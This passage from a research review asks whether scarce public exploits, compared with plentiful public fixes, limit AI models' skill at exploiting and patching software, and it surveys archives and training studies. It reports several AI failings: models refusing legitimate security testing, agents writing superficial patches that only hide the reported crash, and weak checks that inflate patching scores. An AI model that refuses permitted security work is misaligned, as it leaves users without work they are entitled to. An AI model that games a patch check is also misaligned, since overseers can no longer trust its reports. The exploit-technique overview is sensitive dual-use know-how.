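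The standard details also don't include the target's defences, so the counts above can't show how many public exploits would get past current protections. Age gives some indication, since nearly four fifths of the entries Exploit-DB held in 2024 were already there in August 2017. Most were therefore written for the software and defences of that time or earlier. VulnCheck's *Exploit Database Followup* found a wide range of attacks in the archive, along with a "huge amount of low hanging (and possibly useless) exploits".

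### AI-generated exploits

In the newest part of the record, Condon and colleagues report a steady increase in repositories that look like exploits but contain AI-generated code that does nothing to the target. One was presented as an attack on the database program Redis and had 321 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. Where the attack should have happened, the code only wrote log messages. Another repository described a Linux kernel flaw as a flaw in TP-Link routers and cited an Exploit-DB entry that doesn't exist. Google's AI-generated search summary then repeated the claim and cited the repository as its source.

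The most damaging case involved React2Shell, a critical flaw disclosed in December 2025 in a widely used set of tools for building websites. The first public exploit was presented as a working proof of concept, but it never ran the vulnerable code. Researchers copied its attack inputs into their own publications, and copies were still circulating on GitHub when Condon and colleagues wrote. Within four weeks the flaw also had 236 exploits that VulnCheck accepted as valid, more than any other vulnerability in history.

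Other fakes are malicious. Empirical Security describes malware called WebRAT that spreads through repositories offering exploits for recent vulnerabilities. EIP's *PoC artifacts* includes a supposed exploit for cPanel, a program for managing web servers. The supposed exploit only pauses and prints text, but it comes packaged with unrelated code for loading a hidden program.

It is unclear how common this is. VulnCheck (2026) calls much of the AI-generated code "non-functional or outright fake" in its announcement of the report, but gives no percentage. The company says it blocks fake repositories before they enter its database, so its count of 14,422 should exclude the worst of them. Yet it attributes much of the 16.5 per cent rise in CVEs with same-year exploits to low-quality AI-assisted code. VulnCheck sells its own exploits, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the faults of free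 ones, but the cases it describes are specific enough for others to check.

For anyone collecting training data, these fakes are worse than the broken exploits of earlier years. An old exploit that fails because of a missing library still contains the logic of a real attack, while a fabricated one attaches invented logic to a real CVE number. Collectors can't identify the fakes by popularity or tidiness, so they have to run each exploit against the vulnerable program, which takes much longer than downloading it.

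### Which flaws and products have exploits

Public exploits are much more common for some types of flaw than for others. Among 25 common CWE categories, Dang and colleagues found proofs of concept for 43.8 per cent of code-injection CVEs, 38.7 per cent of SQL-injection CVEs and 32.8 per cent of those that let an attacker read files outside the permitted folder. The shares were lowest for out-of-bounds reads, at 10.3 per cent, and incorrect authorisation, at 14.2 per cent.

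The researchers suggest that SQL-injection attacks follow recurring patterns, so an exploit writer can adapt an old one, while flaws in user privileges depend on how a particular system is set up. An out-of-bounds read may leak only a little information, which makes it useful mainly as one step in a longer attack. These reasons don't explain why command injection, which is often simple to exploit, had a share of only 10.7 per cent. The CWE list has a separate category for operating-system commands, so the low figure may partly reflect how people classify these flaws.

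Proofs of concept are more common for memory corruption flaws than their reputation for difficulty suggests. About 28 per cent of CVEs for buffer overflows had one, as did a similar share of those for use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. For these flaws, though, a proof of concept may only crash the program. In Exploit-DB, web applications have been the most common target since 2003, according to Unit 42. Training data drawn from that archive would contain many more attacks on websites than on hardened browsers or operating systems.

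Coverage also varies between products. Dang and colleagues found proofs of concept for 19.2 per cent of CVEs in Apple's iOS, which is closed-source. The figures were much lower for two open-source products, at 1.1 per cent for the MySQL database server and 0.5 per cent for the machine-learning library TensorFlow. A model could therefore read many fixes for TensorFlow but almost no exploits from these archives, while for iOS it could read exploits but few of the fixes.

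Exploit writers also concentrate on famous flaws. Condon and colleagues report that the 100 most-researched CVEs of 2025 account for more than 11 per cent of the exploits for that year's CVEs. Eight of the top ten are in open-source projects. Criminals' interests differ from researchers'. A third of the 2025 CVEs that ransomware groups are known to have used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so someone had a private working exploit for each.

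### Reasoning and failed attempts

Even a good published exploit contains only the version that worked. Its author may first have tried dozens of inputs, misread the memory layout and abandoned several approaches. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, consider the lack of records of this process the main shortage in security training data. They say the missing material includes complete sequences of requests and responses, failed attempts, and attacks that combine several steps. They also want examples of how the same flaw matters more in a bank than on a dating site. Bug bounties produce many public write-ups, but these usually describe the final chain of steps and leave out the search for it.

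Dahiya and colleagues report 49 failures for every success, without explaining how they measured the ratio. They work for a company that trains specialised security models on generated data of this kind, so they have an interest in the shortage being real. But the shortage is hard to dispute, since nobody publishes an archive of exploits that didn't work.

Fix commits have a similar but smaller gap. A commit doesn't show the repairs a developer tried and discarded privately. But open-source developers often discuss a change in public before accepting it, and the discussion can include rejected versions and the reasons for rejecting them. When a fix is incomplete, a later commit corrects it, so the project's history also preserves the mistake.

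### Why few exploits are published

Open-source maintainers have to publish a fix before users can install it, but people who write exploits don't have to publish them and often have good reasons not to.

One reason is the risk to users. Researchers usually report a flaw privately to the supplier, and Dang and colleagues note that suppliers may withhold the proof of concept they receive, since some flaws take a long time to fix. Mozilla holds back test cases until after a release for the same reason. AI companies are now building up private records too. Anthropic has used its Claude models to search for flaws in other people's software, and reported 23,019 findings. Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that only 126 of them had by then become published CVEs. Many of the others may still be awaiting a fix, and some may not be real vulnerabilities.

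Other exploits stay private because the testers companies hire to attack their systems usually agree by contract not to disclose what they find. Dahiya and colleagues attribute the lack of detailed records to these agreements, disclosure norms, and competition between security firms.

Exploits are also worth money. Unit 42 says that many are privately owned and traded on black markets, and considers its 45,450 public ones a small part of the total. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) studied 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the supplier doesn't know about. Such an exploit loses much of its value once public, because the supplier can then fix the flaw. The incentive to keep it secret is strongest for the most difficult targets, where an exploit takes the most work and has the fewest substitutes. Legal sellers keep their exploits private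 too. VulnCheck's own team produced more than three quarters of the commercial-only exploits that Condon and colleagues counted in 2025.

Finally, old exploits take a lot of work to maintain. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, reproducing a flaw took an average of 3 hours if the report included code and 5.5 hours if it didn't, not counting setup of the vulnerable software. Setup was the obstacle for 22 of the 32 CVEs that the researchers could never reproduce. In some cases, the software was closed-source or the vulnerable version was no longer available anywhere.

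Exploit archives also disappear. The National Vulnerability Database still has 11,222 exploit-tagged references to SecurityFocus, which is no longer maintained. A fix commit from the same years is usually still in the project's repository, along with the code it repaired.

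## Three explanations of exploit skill and what each predicts

Far more flaws in open-source software have a public fix than a public exploit. Whether this shortage of exploits holds models back depends on how they learn exploitation. They may learn it from worked examples, in which case the shortage would limit them. They may instead transfer it from ordinary programming, debugging and long-running agent work, for which training data is plentiful. Or they may learn it through practice, attacking flawed programs while another program checks the results. Each explanation could be partly right, but they predict different results when a developer changes the training data.

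### Learning from worked examples

The best evidence that examples matter comes from research on factual recall. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25 per cent of questions right when there were around 10 such documents, and over 55 per cent when there were 10,000. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that those questions were not simply harder.

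The researchers then trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had few, because the model had not learned those answers even with the documents included.

Writing an exploit involves much more than recalling a fact, so coding tests in different programming languages are a closer comparison. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, gave four models the same tasks in nine languages. The models solved 59 to 89 per cent of the hardest tasks in Python and Java, and 27 to 84 per cent in five less common languages. They solved 0 to 1 per cent in Gleam and MoonBit, which are too new to appear much in training data.

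Skill isn't proportional to the number of examples. Racket, one of the less common languages, has about a thousandth as many GitHub repositories as Python, yet every model solved at least 27 per cent of the tasks in it. Success rates collapse when examples are almost absent, and a little data then improves them considerably. Further pretraining on the few public Gleam and MoonBit repositories raised the success rate to about 15 per cent, and restoring the models' ability to follow instructions afterwards raised it above 25 per cent. If exploits follow the same pattern, the shortage of examples would matter little for common attacks on websites but a great deal for hardened targets with hardly any public exploits.

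*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) found an even sharper drop with newer models. It used 80 small programming problems and five deliberately strange languages, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than about 11 per cent in any of the five. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points. These languages are hard by design as well as rare, so scarcity can't explain the whole drop.

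### What a fix reveals about its exploit

Public fixes may also be useful training examples, because a fix reveals part of how to exploit the flaw it repairs. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) describes how security companies routinely compared patched programs with earlier versions to find flaws that suppliers wouldn't describe. They needed the details to write rules for detecting attacks. Criminal groups made the same comparisons.

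In the same year, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of this work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. They observed that programmers usually fix an input-validation flaw by adding the missing check, which shows where the flaw is and what triggers it. An input that fails the check in the new version, such as an overlong caption in the image reader, will probably trigger the flaw in the old one. Their system looked for new checks, worked out what input would reach and fail one, and tested such an input on the old program. It produced an exploit for each of the five Microsoft programs in their experiments, usually within minutes. They knew of no public exploit for three of the five flaws.

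However, they counted any input that violates a chosen safety rule as an exploit. Three of their five exploits at first only crashed the program, and gaining control meant repeating the attack until the memory layout happened to be right. The method also works only if the fix adds a check that an input can fail. It would not have worked if the programmer had fixed the image reader by reserving more memory for captions.

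Errata Security objected that the system automated only the quickest of five steps. In its experience, the hardest part was constructing a file or network message that reaches the faulty function. Getting the program to run the attacker's code could then take several more days.

Even so, the roughly 50,000 distinct public fixes are also partial exploit examples, at least for a model that can reason from a fix to an exploit. They lack the later steps of an exploit, where public exploits are also weakest.

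### Transfer from general coding

Many of those later steps resemble ordinary programming. Someone who writes an exploit has to build a file that passes a checksum, read a debugger's output and work out why the last attempt failed. Coding agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks, constantly do this kind of work, so a good enough agent might need few examples of exploits.

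The strange languages are a good test of this idea. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reused four of them, but let the models edit files and run code without limit. In the earlier experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved at most 6.2 per cent of the Brainfuck problems, even with several rounds of feedback. As an agent, it solved 79 of the 80. It mostly wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, and when the researchers banned this, it solved only 29. The model had been given no extra Brainfuck to learn from, so its skill in Python and the chance to experiment made up for the missing examples.

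Other models did much worse. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3 per cent across the four languages, against 99.7 per cent for GPT-5.4, although the two scored within two points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of repairing Python projects. Written advice based on a stronger model's approach hardly helped the weaker ones. With a small library of helper code that contained no solved problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7. Transfer therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, and a small amount of the right material can help models of intermediate ability most.

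Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview may be an example from security itself. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe it as a general-purpose model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI article, attributes its skills to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

Exploitation may not transfer as well as Brainfuck did. The agents could see exactly what their programs printed, whereas a hardened target may just crash. Programmers also try to prevent memory corruption and have little reason to learn how to use it to control a program.

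### Practice with automatic checks

Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the answers are to verify. Ideally, everyone agrees on what counts as a good answer, and a program can check many answers within seconds. The check should also track quality closely and distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, and most benchmarks are easy to check. But Wei notes that benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular, which weakens this evidence.

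Exploitation fits most of the conditions. One working attack proves that the flaw is exploitable on that target, and a program can often confirm it with little computation. Chen and colleagues describe Cybench, a test built from hacking competitions, in which the agent has to recover a secret string. The scoring program compares the agent's answer with the right one and awards 1 or 0. The weakness is that a nearly finished exploit gets the same 0 as nonsense, so a model that never succeeds against a hardened browser gets no signal from its attempts. The model may need examples or transferred skills to get its first few successes.

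Patches are much harder to check. A correct patch has to block every input that triggers the flaw and leave everything else working, and no finite set of tests can fully confirm either. Even professionals write faulty patches. *SoK* (2025) cites an earlier finding that about 12 per cent of security patches are defective, with 7 per cent not fully fixing the flaw and 5 per cent introducing a new one.

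The usual automatic check of a patch is to rerun the known exploit. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) set one AI agent to patch known flaws in 101 cases and another to attack the patched programs. In 41 per cent of runs, the attacker found a different exploit for the same flaw after the patch had blocked the original one. Official fixes had similar gaps. In 2016, the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library, added a check to stop archives from writing files outside their intended folder. The check still let some through, and the developers did not correct it for more than nine years.

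*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weak checks overstate AI agents' success at patching. It tested 11 agents on 213 patching tasks in C and C++. The top three blocked the original crashing input in over 97 per cent of tasks. When the researchers tried further crashing inputs, this fell to between 75 and 82 per cent, and when they also checked that the program still behaved correctly, only about half the patches passed. On average, testing with one input inflated the agents' success rates by a factor of 1.83. The drop may be larger than for typical flaws, because the researchers chose flaws where the correct fix is not where the program crashes.

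An agent wrote a superficial patch for a bug in mruby, an implementation of the Ruby programming language. The bug was in the compiler, but the crash happened later, when the compiled program ran. The agent added a check where the crash happened. This stopped the reported crash, but similar operations could still fail, and some programs would silently produce wrong results.

Better checks for patches need a lot of human work. Shen and colleagues audited the reference fix for every task by hand. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too slow for today's backlog of flaws. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports that each of its 23 generated patches stopped an exploit that worked again once the patch was removed, but doesn't treat this as proof that the patches are correct.

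If skill comes mainly from practice, models could improve faster at exploitation than at repair, even though exploitation has fewer public examples. Training with weak patch checks might teach a model to hide crashes.

### Other reasons for a measured gap

Exploiting a flaw may simply be harder than fixing it. A good fix can be one added line, while an exploit fails if any step does. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) distinguish between turning a flaw into a basic building block for an attack and combining several blocks into a complete attack. The research group Epoch AI points out that finding the flaw is also a separate skill. Chen and colleagues cite a project in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, but hundreds of exploitation attempts, costing about $4,000, produced only two successes. Browser exploits are both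 scarce and difficult, so this result can't show which of the two was the cause. Researchers could help separate them by timing human experts as they fix and exploit the same flaws, much as Kandpal and colleagues compared their models with people.

Models may also refuse. In early tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 refused about 40 per cent of exploit requests and GPT-5 more than 82 per cent. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused fewer than 10 per cent after small changes to the prompt. Dahiya and colleagues, who promote their own security models, report that GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security testing in two or three of every five runs. If fine-tuning on exploits makes a model less likely to refuse, its score will rise even if it has learned nothing new about exploitation, so researchers need to count refusals separately.

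Finally, tests may score exploits and patches by different standards. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score each exploit out of 26 by comparing it with a reference rather than running it. The total included 4 points for avoiding damage and 1 for documentation. A patching test that only replays one crashing input is lenient in a different way, so the difference between the two scores would be meaningless.

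Models can also score higher on repair tests by remembering published fixes. Shen and colleagues found that 25 per cent of agents' patches on an older public test closely resembled the developers' own fixes. Some of this resemblance may be coincidence, since a flaw such as a missing length check has one obvious repair. Any resemblance that does come from memory supports the idea that examples matter, but it is weak evidence of how well a model would repair a new flaw.

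### Telling the explanations apart

Removing exploits from the training data may reveal little about where exploit skill comes from. If public exploits are already too rare for a model to learn much from, removing them will have little effect, as happened when documents about rare facts were removed. The training data would also still contain the fixes, which give clues about how to trigger each flaw. A large drop in skill would be more informative, provided the developer removed only exploits. When a company such as Moonshot removes a broader range of attack material, any part of that material could account for the effect.

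The results of adding data are harder to interpret because researchers can usually afford to retrain only small models, which may depend on examples far more than the strongest models do. The experiments with strange languages showed that this difference can be large.

Transfer and practice are the hardest explanations to separate, because developers also train general coding skill through practice with automatic checks. They differ in whether that practice included security tasks. Transfer predicts that exploit skill will rise even without such tasks.

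| Explanation | Exploit data added | Exploit data removed | No exploit data, but coding skill rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Large gains, mostly on the types of flaw and target covered, and largest where examples were nearly absent | Large losses where examples were common, small ones where they were already rare | Exploit skill changes little and falls further behind repair |
| Transfer from coding | Small gains for strong agents, possibly larger ones for weaker models | Little loss if the general coding data stays | Exploit skill rises too, even without practice on security tasks |
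| Practice with automatic checks | Examples help the model reach its first successes, after which further practice helps more | Little loss if the practice tasks stay, but a large one if they go too | Exploit skill rises mainly if training includes security tasks that a program can check |

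## What training on public fixes and public exploits changes

The most direct way to test whether examples matter is to train a model on more of them and compare it with the same model before that training. Researchers have often done this with fix commits, usually to teach models to detect vulnerabilities, but much less often with exploits. Most of these studies used small open models, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

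### Many labelled fixes, little skill

Early results on detecting vulnerable code looked good partly because the test data were flawed. Ding and colleagues, who built the PrimeVul dataset, fine-tuned five open models to label C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. After training on the Big-Vul dataset, one of them, the 7-billion-parameter version of StarCoder2, had an F1 score of 68.26 out of 100 on Big-Vul's test functions. F1 is high only if most of a model's alarms are right and it catches most of the vulnerable functions. On PrimeVul, which has far fewer wrong labels and no copies shared between training and test, the same model labeled almost every function safe and scored 3.09.

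Training on the cleaner data raised the score only to 18.05, although PrimeVul's training set has 5,574 vulnerable functions and 178,853 safe ones. Given pairs of vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, this model judged both correctly in 2.3 per cent of pairs, compared with about 23 per cent for random guessing. In a smaller model, giving the rare vulnerable functions more weight during training made little difference.

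Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on PrimeVul. The original model, given two examples in its prompt, got 5.67 per cent of the pairs right. After fine-tuning, it got 1.24 per cent of the same pairs right. The training data had three safe functions for every vulnerable one, and the model apparently learned to favour the answer "safe".

This evidence is mostly of historical interest now, since the models were weak by today's standards and the fine-tuned ones answered without reasoning. It still counts against the simplest version of the worked-examples explanation, in which a model gets good at security by reading enough labelled fixes. A label carries very little information. The two versions of the image reader, for example, differ by one comparison, and the label "vulnerable" doesn't show which line matters or why.

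### Explanations instead of labels

Later work got better results from the same kind of data by training models to explain their answers. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on PrimeVul's original training set and got poor results. They blamed the remaining wrong labels and functions that nobody could judge without seeing the surrounding code. They then used only repaired functions as safe examples. The model learned shortcuts, because a repaired function often differs from the vulnerable one by a single line, and some of the repairs were faulty.

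Nie and colleagues succeeded with a filtered set of about 13,000 samples, some of which came from artificial test programs rather than fix commits. Two larger models wrote out their reasoning for the samples, and the researchers discarded any reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Developers can often skip this step in mathematics and general coding, where flawed reasoning still teaches a model how to structure its thinking. The researchers suspect that a small model already knows enough about those subjects to tolerate some errors, but has to learn security knowledge during fine-tuning.

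On Nie and colleagues' tests, the finished model beat OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models in early 2025. It also recognised types of flaw missing from its training data, and flaws in Java, although it had trained only on Python, C and C++. Adding reasoning about general coding problems did not help. The team thinks pretraining had already covered that material. If so, this small model lacked security examples rather than general coding practice. That would be modest evidence for the worked-examples explanation over transfer.

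*From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) provides a clearer comparison with an untrained model. Its 15,594 training samples come from C and C++ fix commits. Half are vulnerable functions and half are the repaired versions, each accompanied by the definitions and other functions it depends on. A test pair counts as correct only if the model correctly identifies the flaw and its cause in the old version and recognises that the new version no longer has that flaw. The test fixes were all more recent than the training ones.

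Before training, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, got 7.45 per cent of pairs right. Fine-tuning on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model with more than 100 times as many parameters, raised this to 14.95 per cent. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 21.08 per cent, close to DeepSeek-R1's 21.55 per cent.

These scores come from another model's verdicts, which seem reliable. People checked 400 of them and disagreed with one, and the final score was 20.89 per cent when a second model did the judging. The scoring is generous in that an answer still counts as correct if the model reports an unrelated flaw in a repaired function, because nobody knows whether the function has other flaws. Even after training, the model fails on nearly four in five pairs.

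How the researchers used the fixes made a large difference. In one version, they gave the teacher the CVE description, the commit message and the change, and asked it to explain the flaw. The explanations were accurate, but students trained on them began to invent CVE numbers and flaws that weren't in the code, and scored about a third as well as students whose teacher worked from the code alone. Two earlier training methods that share this problem left Qwen3-4B at 5.36 and 4.63 per cent, below where it started.

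In the reinforcement learning stage, a judge model compared the student's explanation with details from the fix commit and its CVE record, and rewarded the student for finding the right cause. When the researchers rewarded only the correct verdict, the student did worse than after fine-tuning alone, because lucky guesses earned the same reward as sound reasoning. When they rewarded naming the right CWE category, the student learned to call nearly everything safe. Nie and colleagues failed in a similar way when they tried reinforcement learning.

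Models often call a vulnerable function vulnerable without identifying the right cause. Li and colleagues examined 400 of the untrained model's answers about vulnerable functions. In 138 of them, the model correctly called the function vulnerable, but the reported percentages imply that it identified the right cause in only about 15 of those cases. Studies that score only the verdict, as most older ones do, could therefore overstate a model's understanding several times over.

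The number of fixes still mattered once the training signal was sound. In one experiment, the researchers removed pairs that the fine-tuned model always or never got right, because they expected it to learn little from them. Removing these pairs lowered the score after reinforcement learning from 18.77 to 16.02 per cent. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a larger collection of fixes would help further.

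### From detecting flaws to repairing them

The largest experiment on repair used ordinary bugs. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) collected 24 million merged pull requests from GitHub, filtered them to about 11 million, and selected from these the ones that answered a bug report. They had Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, write a change from each report and the relevant files. A program then rewarded the model according to how closely the text of its change matched the developer's. The program never ran the code, so a correct repair written differently could earn a low reward.

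The model was tested on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and given the files that needed changing. It repaired 5.4 per cent of the bugs without further training, 29.6 per cent with fine-tuning on worked examples based on the same pull requests, and 34.8 per cent with reinforcement learning.

Much of this gain may come from learning the required edit format rather than from better repair. Only 12.2 per cent of the untrained model's answers followed the format, and the rest failed automatically. Among its correctly formatted answers, it repaired about 44 per cent of the bugs, against 36 per cent for the model after reinforcement learning. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained model, since the untrained one may have managed the format mainly on easy bugs. With voting among 20 attempts, the untrained model repaired 16.6 per cent of all the bugs, or about 37 per cent of those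 for which it produced a usable edit.

Results on other tasks are better evidence that the model learned something. Wei and colleagues trained it only on repairing bugs, but its score on a test of reasoning about what short programs do rose from 60.5 to 71.6 per cent. Its mathematics score rose from 70.9 to 73.7 per cent under lenient marking that ignored most formatting errors. The version fine-tuned on worked examples also improved at reasoning about programs, but got slightly worse at writing them.

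Evidence on repairing security flaws is thinner. SeCuRepair, the system in *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025), combines reasoning by a larger model with reinforcement learning. It beat ordinary fine-tuning of the same 7-billion-parameter model by 22 per cent on Big-Vul and 21 per cent on PrimeVul. But the metric, CodeBLEU, measures how closely the model's patch resembles the developer's, and a patch could score well while leaving out the comparison that fixes the flaw. The baseline was also trained on fixes, so these figures show the value of a better training method rather than of the fixes themselves.

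Muennighoff and colleagues did run the repaired functions in the StarCoder experiment, but these too had only ordinary bugs. These studies give good reason to think that training on records of past changes helps models repair code, but they don't establish how many more vulnerabilities a model can correctly patch after training on security fixes.

### Training on rewritten exploits

The main experiment on exploits is by Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Cisco. They wanted to know whether good data could make a small model useful for writing exploits. They started with Exploit-DB entries tied to a CVE and dropped those that were too short, too vague or only for Windows. They then used Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to rewrite the remaining exploits more clearly and completely and to add its reasoning.

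This left 4,503 CVEs in 126 CWE categories, fewer than a fifth of the about 24,300 CVEs that Wang and colleagues had matched to Exploit-DB entries. SQL injection accounts for 18.7 per cent of the training set and general memory errors for 17.9 per cent. Path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder, is third at 5.3 per cent.

The student was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers tested it on two groups of CVEs kept out of the fine-tuning data. One had 46 cases of remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine over a network, and the other had 22 cases of path traversal. The researchers also gave the same test to 17 untuned models, including Qwen3-8B itself.

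They also varied how much they told each model about the vulnerability. At level 1, the model received only the CVE description. Level 2 added the CVE number, and level 3 added structured details from the NVD, such as the type of flaw. Level 4 replaced the NVD details with a GitHub security advisory, level 5 supplied both, and level 6 added related material from GitHub, which can include commits. Scores rose substantially between levels 2 and 3 and then flattened. The models apparently gained little from the extra GitHub material, but this is a weak test of how much a fix reveals, because such material wasn't available for every CVE and wasn't always a fix.

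The student's training and the main results both use level 5. GPT-5.2 compared each exploit with the Exploit-DB version and gave it up to 26 points under eight headings. Fine-tuning raised the student's average score on remote code execution from 6.58 to 9.38 but lowered it on path traversal from 13.53 to 10.18.

| What the judge scored | Maximum | Remote code execution, before | After | Path traversal, before | After |
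|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting the right flaw | 5 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 2.06 | 1.46 |
| Reproducibility | 5 | 1.04 | 1.76 | 2.16 | 2.10 |
| Avoiding damage | 4 | 1.93 | 2.80 | 3.49 | 2.64 |
| Checking whether the attack succeeded | 4 | 1.31 | 1.47 | 2.68 | 1.89 |
| Clear logic | 3 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.98 | 1.48 |
| Safeguards against unintended use | 2 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Implementation quality | 2 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
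| Documentation | 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Total | 26 | 6.58 | 9.38 | 13.53 | 10.18 |

The improvement on remote code execution is much less impressive when broken down by scoring category. The category closest to real exploit skill is targeting, which covers whether the code attacks the right flaw in the right way. The student gained only 0.26 points there and finished with about 1 out of 5. About half of the total gain came from avoiding damage, tidier implementation and better documentation, all of which can improve even if the exploit still doesn't work.

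Eleven of the 17 larger untuned models scored higher than the fine-tuned student on remote code execution. The highest score was 16.96, from o3. Kimi K2.5, which rewrote the training data, scored 14.54, and Qwen3-30B, a larger model from the student's own family, scored 10.44. The student outscored GPT-4o and both Llama 4 models, so fine-tuning made up for some of the difference in size. On path traversal, only two of the 17 scored lower than the student.

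### How far to trust the exploit scores

GPT-5.2 judged the exploits only by reading them, and a reader can easily miss a wrong address or parameter that would stop an exploit from working. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models being judged, and came second. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the known biases of such judges and say future work should rely mainly on running the code.

Another problem is that the judge must give an answer with no real exploit zero under every heading except the one for checking success. GPT-5 scored just 4.10 on remote code execution, and over half of that came from the heading for checking success, which suggests that it often left out the exploit. That would fit its high refusal rate in the researchers' early tests, although they say these results exclude rejected answers. The same rule could inflate the student's gain. If fine-tuning only made the student supply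 a complete exploit more often, its scores for avoiding damage and for documentation would go up even if the exploits were no better.

It is also hard to tell how much Exploit-DB contributed, because the training examples combine its information with Kimi K2.5's ability to repair and explain exploits. To separate the two, the researchers could have trained one student model on the original entries and another on exploits that Kimi wrote without seeing them. They say that rewriting the entries produced better examples than either alternative, but they give no scores for students trained on the alternatives. The detection studies have a similar problem because their students also learned from a larger model's reasoning.

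The test CVEs date from 2000 to 2025 and all have public exploits. Some are famous, such as the 2021 flaw in the logging library Log4j. Those exploits may have been in the models' pretraining data, so the test can't show how well the models would handle a new vulnerability. With 46 CVEs in one group and 22 in the other, a few unusual cases could move the averages noticeably. The reported student was the best of many training runs, which tends to inflate the result on a test this small.

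The decline on path traversal fits poorly with the worked-examples explanation, which predicts gains on the types of flaw that the training data cover. Path traversal was the third most common category in the training set, with 234 CVEs. The researchers suggest that these attacks follow simple patterns that a model can memorise, while remote code execution often requires reasoning through several steps. If so, training on long chains of reasoning may have made the student worse at the simpler task. The researchers also noticed that some badly configured training runs improved performance on path traversal and harmed it on remote code execution. The student's original path traversal score was already close to Kimi's 15.09, which left less room for improvement but doesn't explain the decline.

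### What the data bought on each side

| Study | Training data | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Labelled functions from PrimeVul | GPT-3.5 | Pairs with both verdicts correct | 5.67% | 1.24% |
| Li and colleagues | 15,594 samples from fix commits | Qwen3-4B | Pairs correct, with the right cause | 7.45% | 21.08% |
| Wei and colleagues | Bug fixes selected from 11 million pull requests | Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary bugs repaired | 5.4% | 34.8% |
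| Chen and colleagues | Rewritten exploits for 4,503 CVEs | Qwen3-8B | Remote code execution, out of 26 | 6.58 | 9.38 |
| Chen and colleagues | The same | Qwen3-8B | Path traversal, out of 26 | 13.53 | 10.18 |

Training on fixes appears to have improved models more than training on exploits, but part of the difference comes from the training methods. Li and colleagues, who trained a detection model on fixes, got almost half of their gain from reinforcement learning, whereas the exploit study used only fine-tuning. With fine-tuning alone, the detection model closed 53 per cent of the gap to its teacher. The exploit model closed 35 per cent of the gap to Kimi on remote code execution, but fell further behind Kimi on path traversal.

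This comparison depends on the measure. As a share of the maximum score, fine-tuning on exploits for 4,503 CVEs gained about 11 percentage points on remote code execution, while fine-tuning for detection on a collection of about 7,800 pairs gained 7.5 points. The gain was therefore larger per exploit than per fix. But points for a well-documented exploit aren't equivalent to points for finding the cause of a flaw, so neither calculation settles which kind of data is more valuable.

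Chen and colleagues also did not report how the score changes with the number of exploits. Perhaps the first few hundred taught the student model the expected format and the rest added little, or perhaps another 4,500 would have produced the same gain again. Anyone estimating how much specialised data would close the gap needs to know which. Chen and colleagues want to cover more types of flaw, but say each type would need additional filtering and cleaning.

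Dahiya and colleagues come closest to a matched experiment. They trained an attack model and a defence model from the same open model with 80 billion parameters, using tens of thousands of generated examples. Each pair of examples described how to find and test a flaw, and how to diagnose and repair it. On a detection test, the defence model scored an F1 of 87.3, beat six leading general models and raised the fewest false alarms.

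However, the researchers give no score for the original model on this test, so the effect of the training is unknown. They tested the attack model on different tasks, as part of a larger system that searches websites for flaws, and say only that it found about as many flaws as Claude did in the same role. They also generated some of the training data from "benchmark targets", so the training may have included the websites used to test the model.

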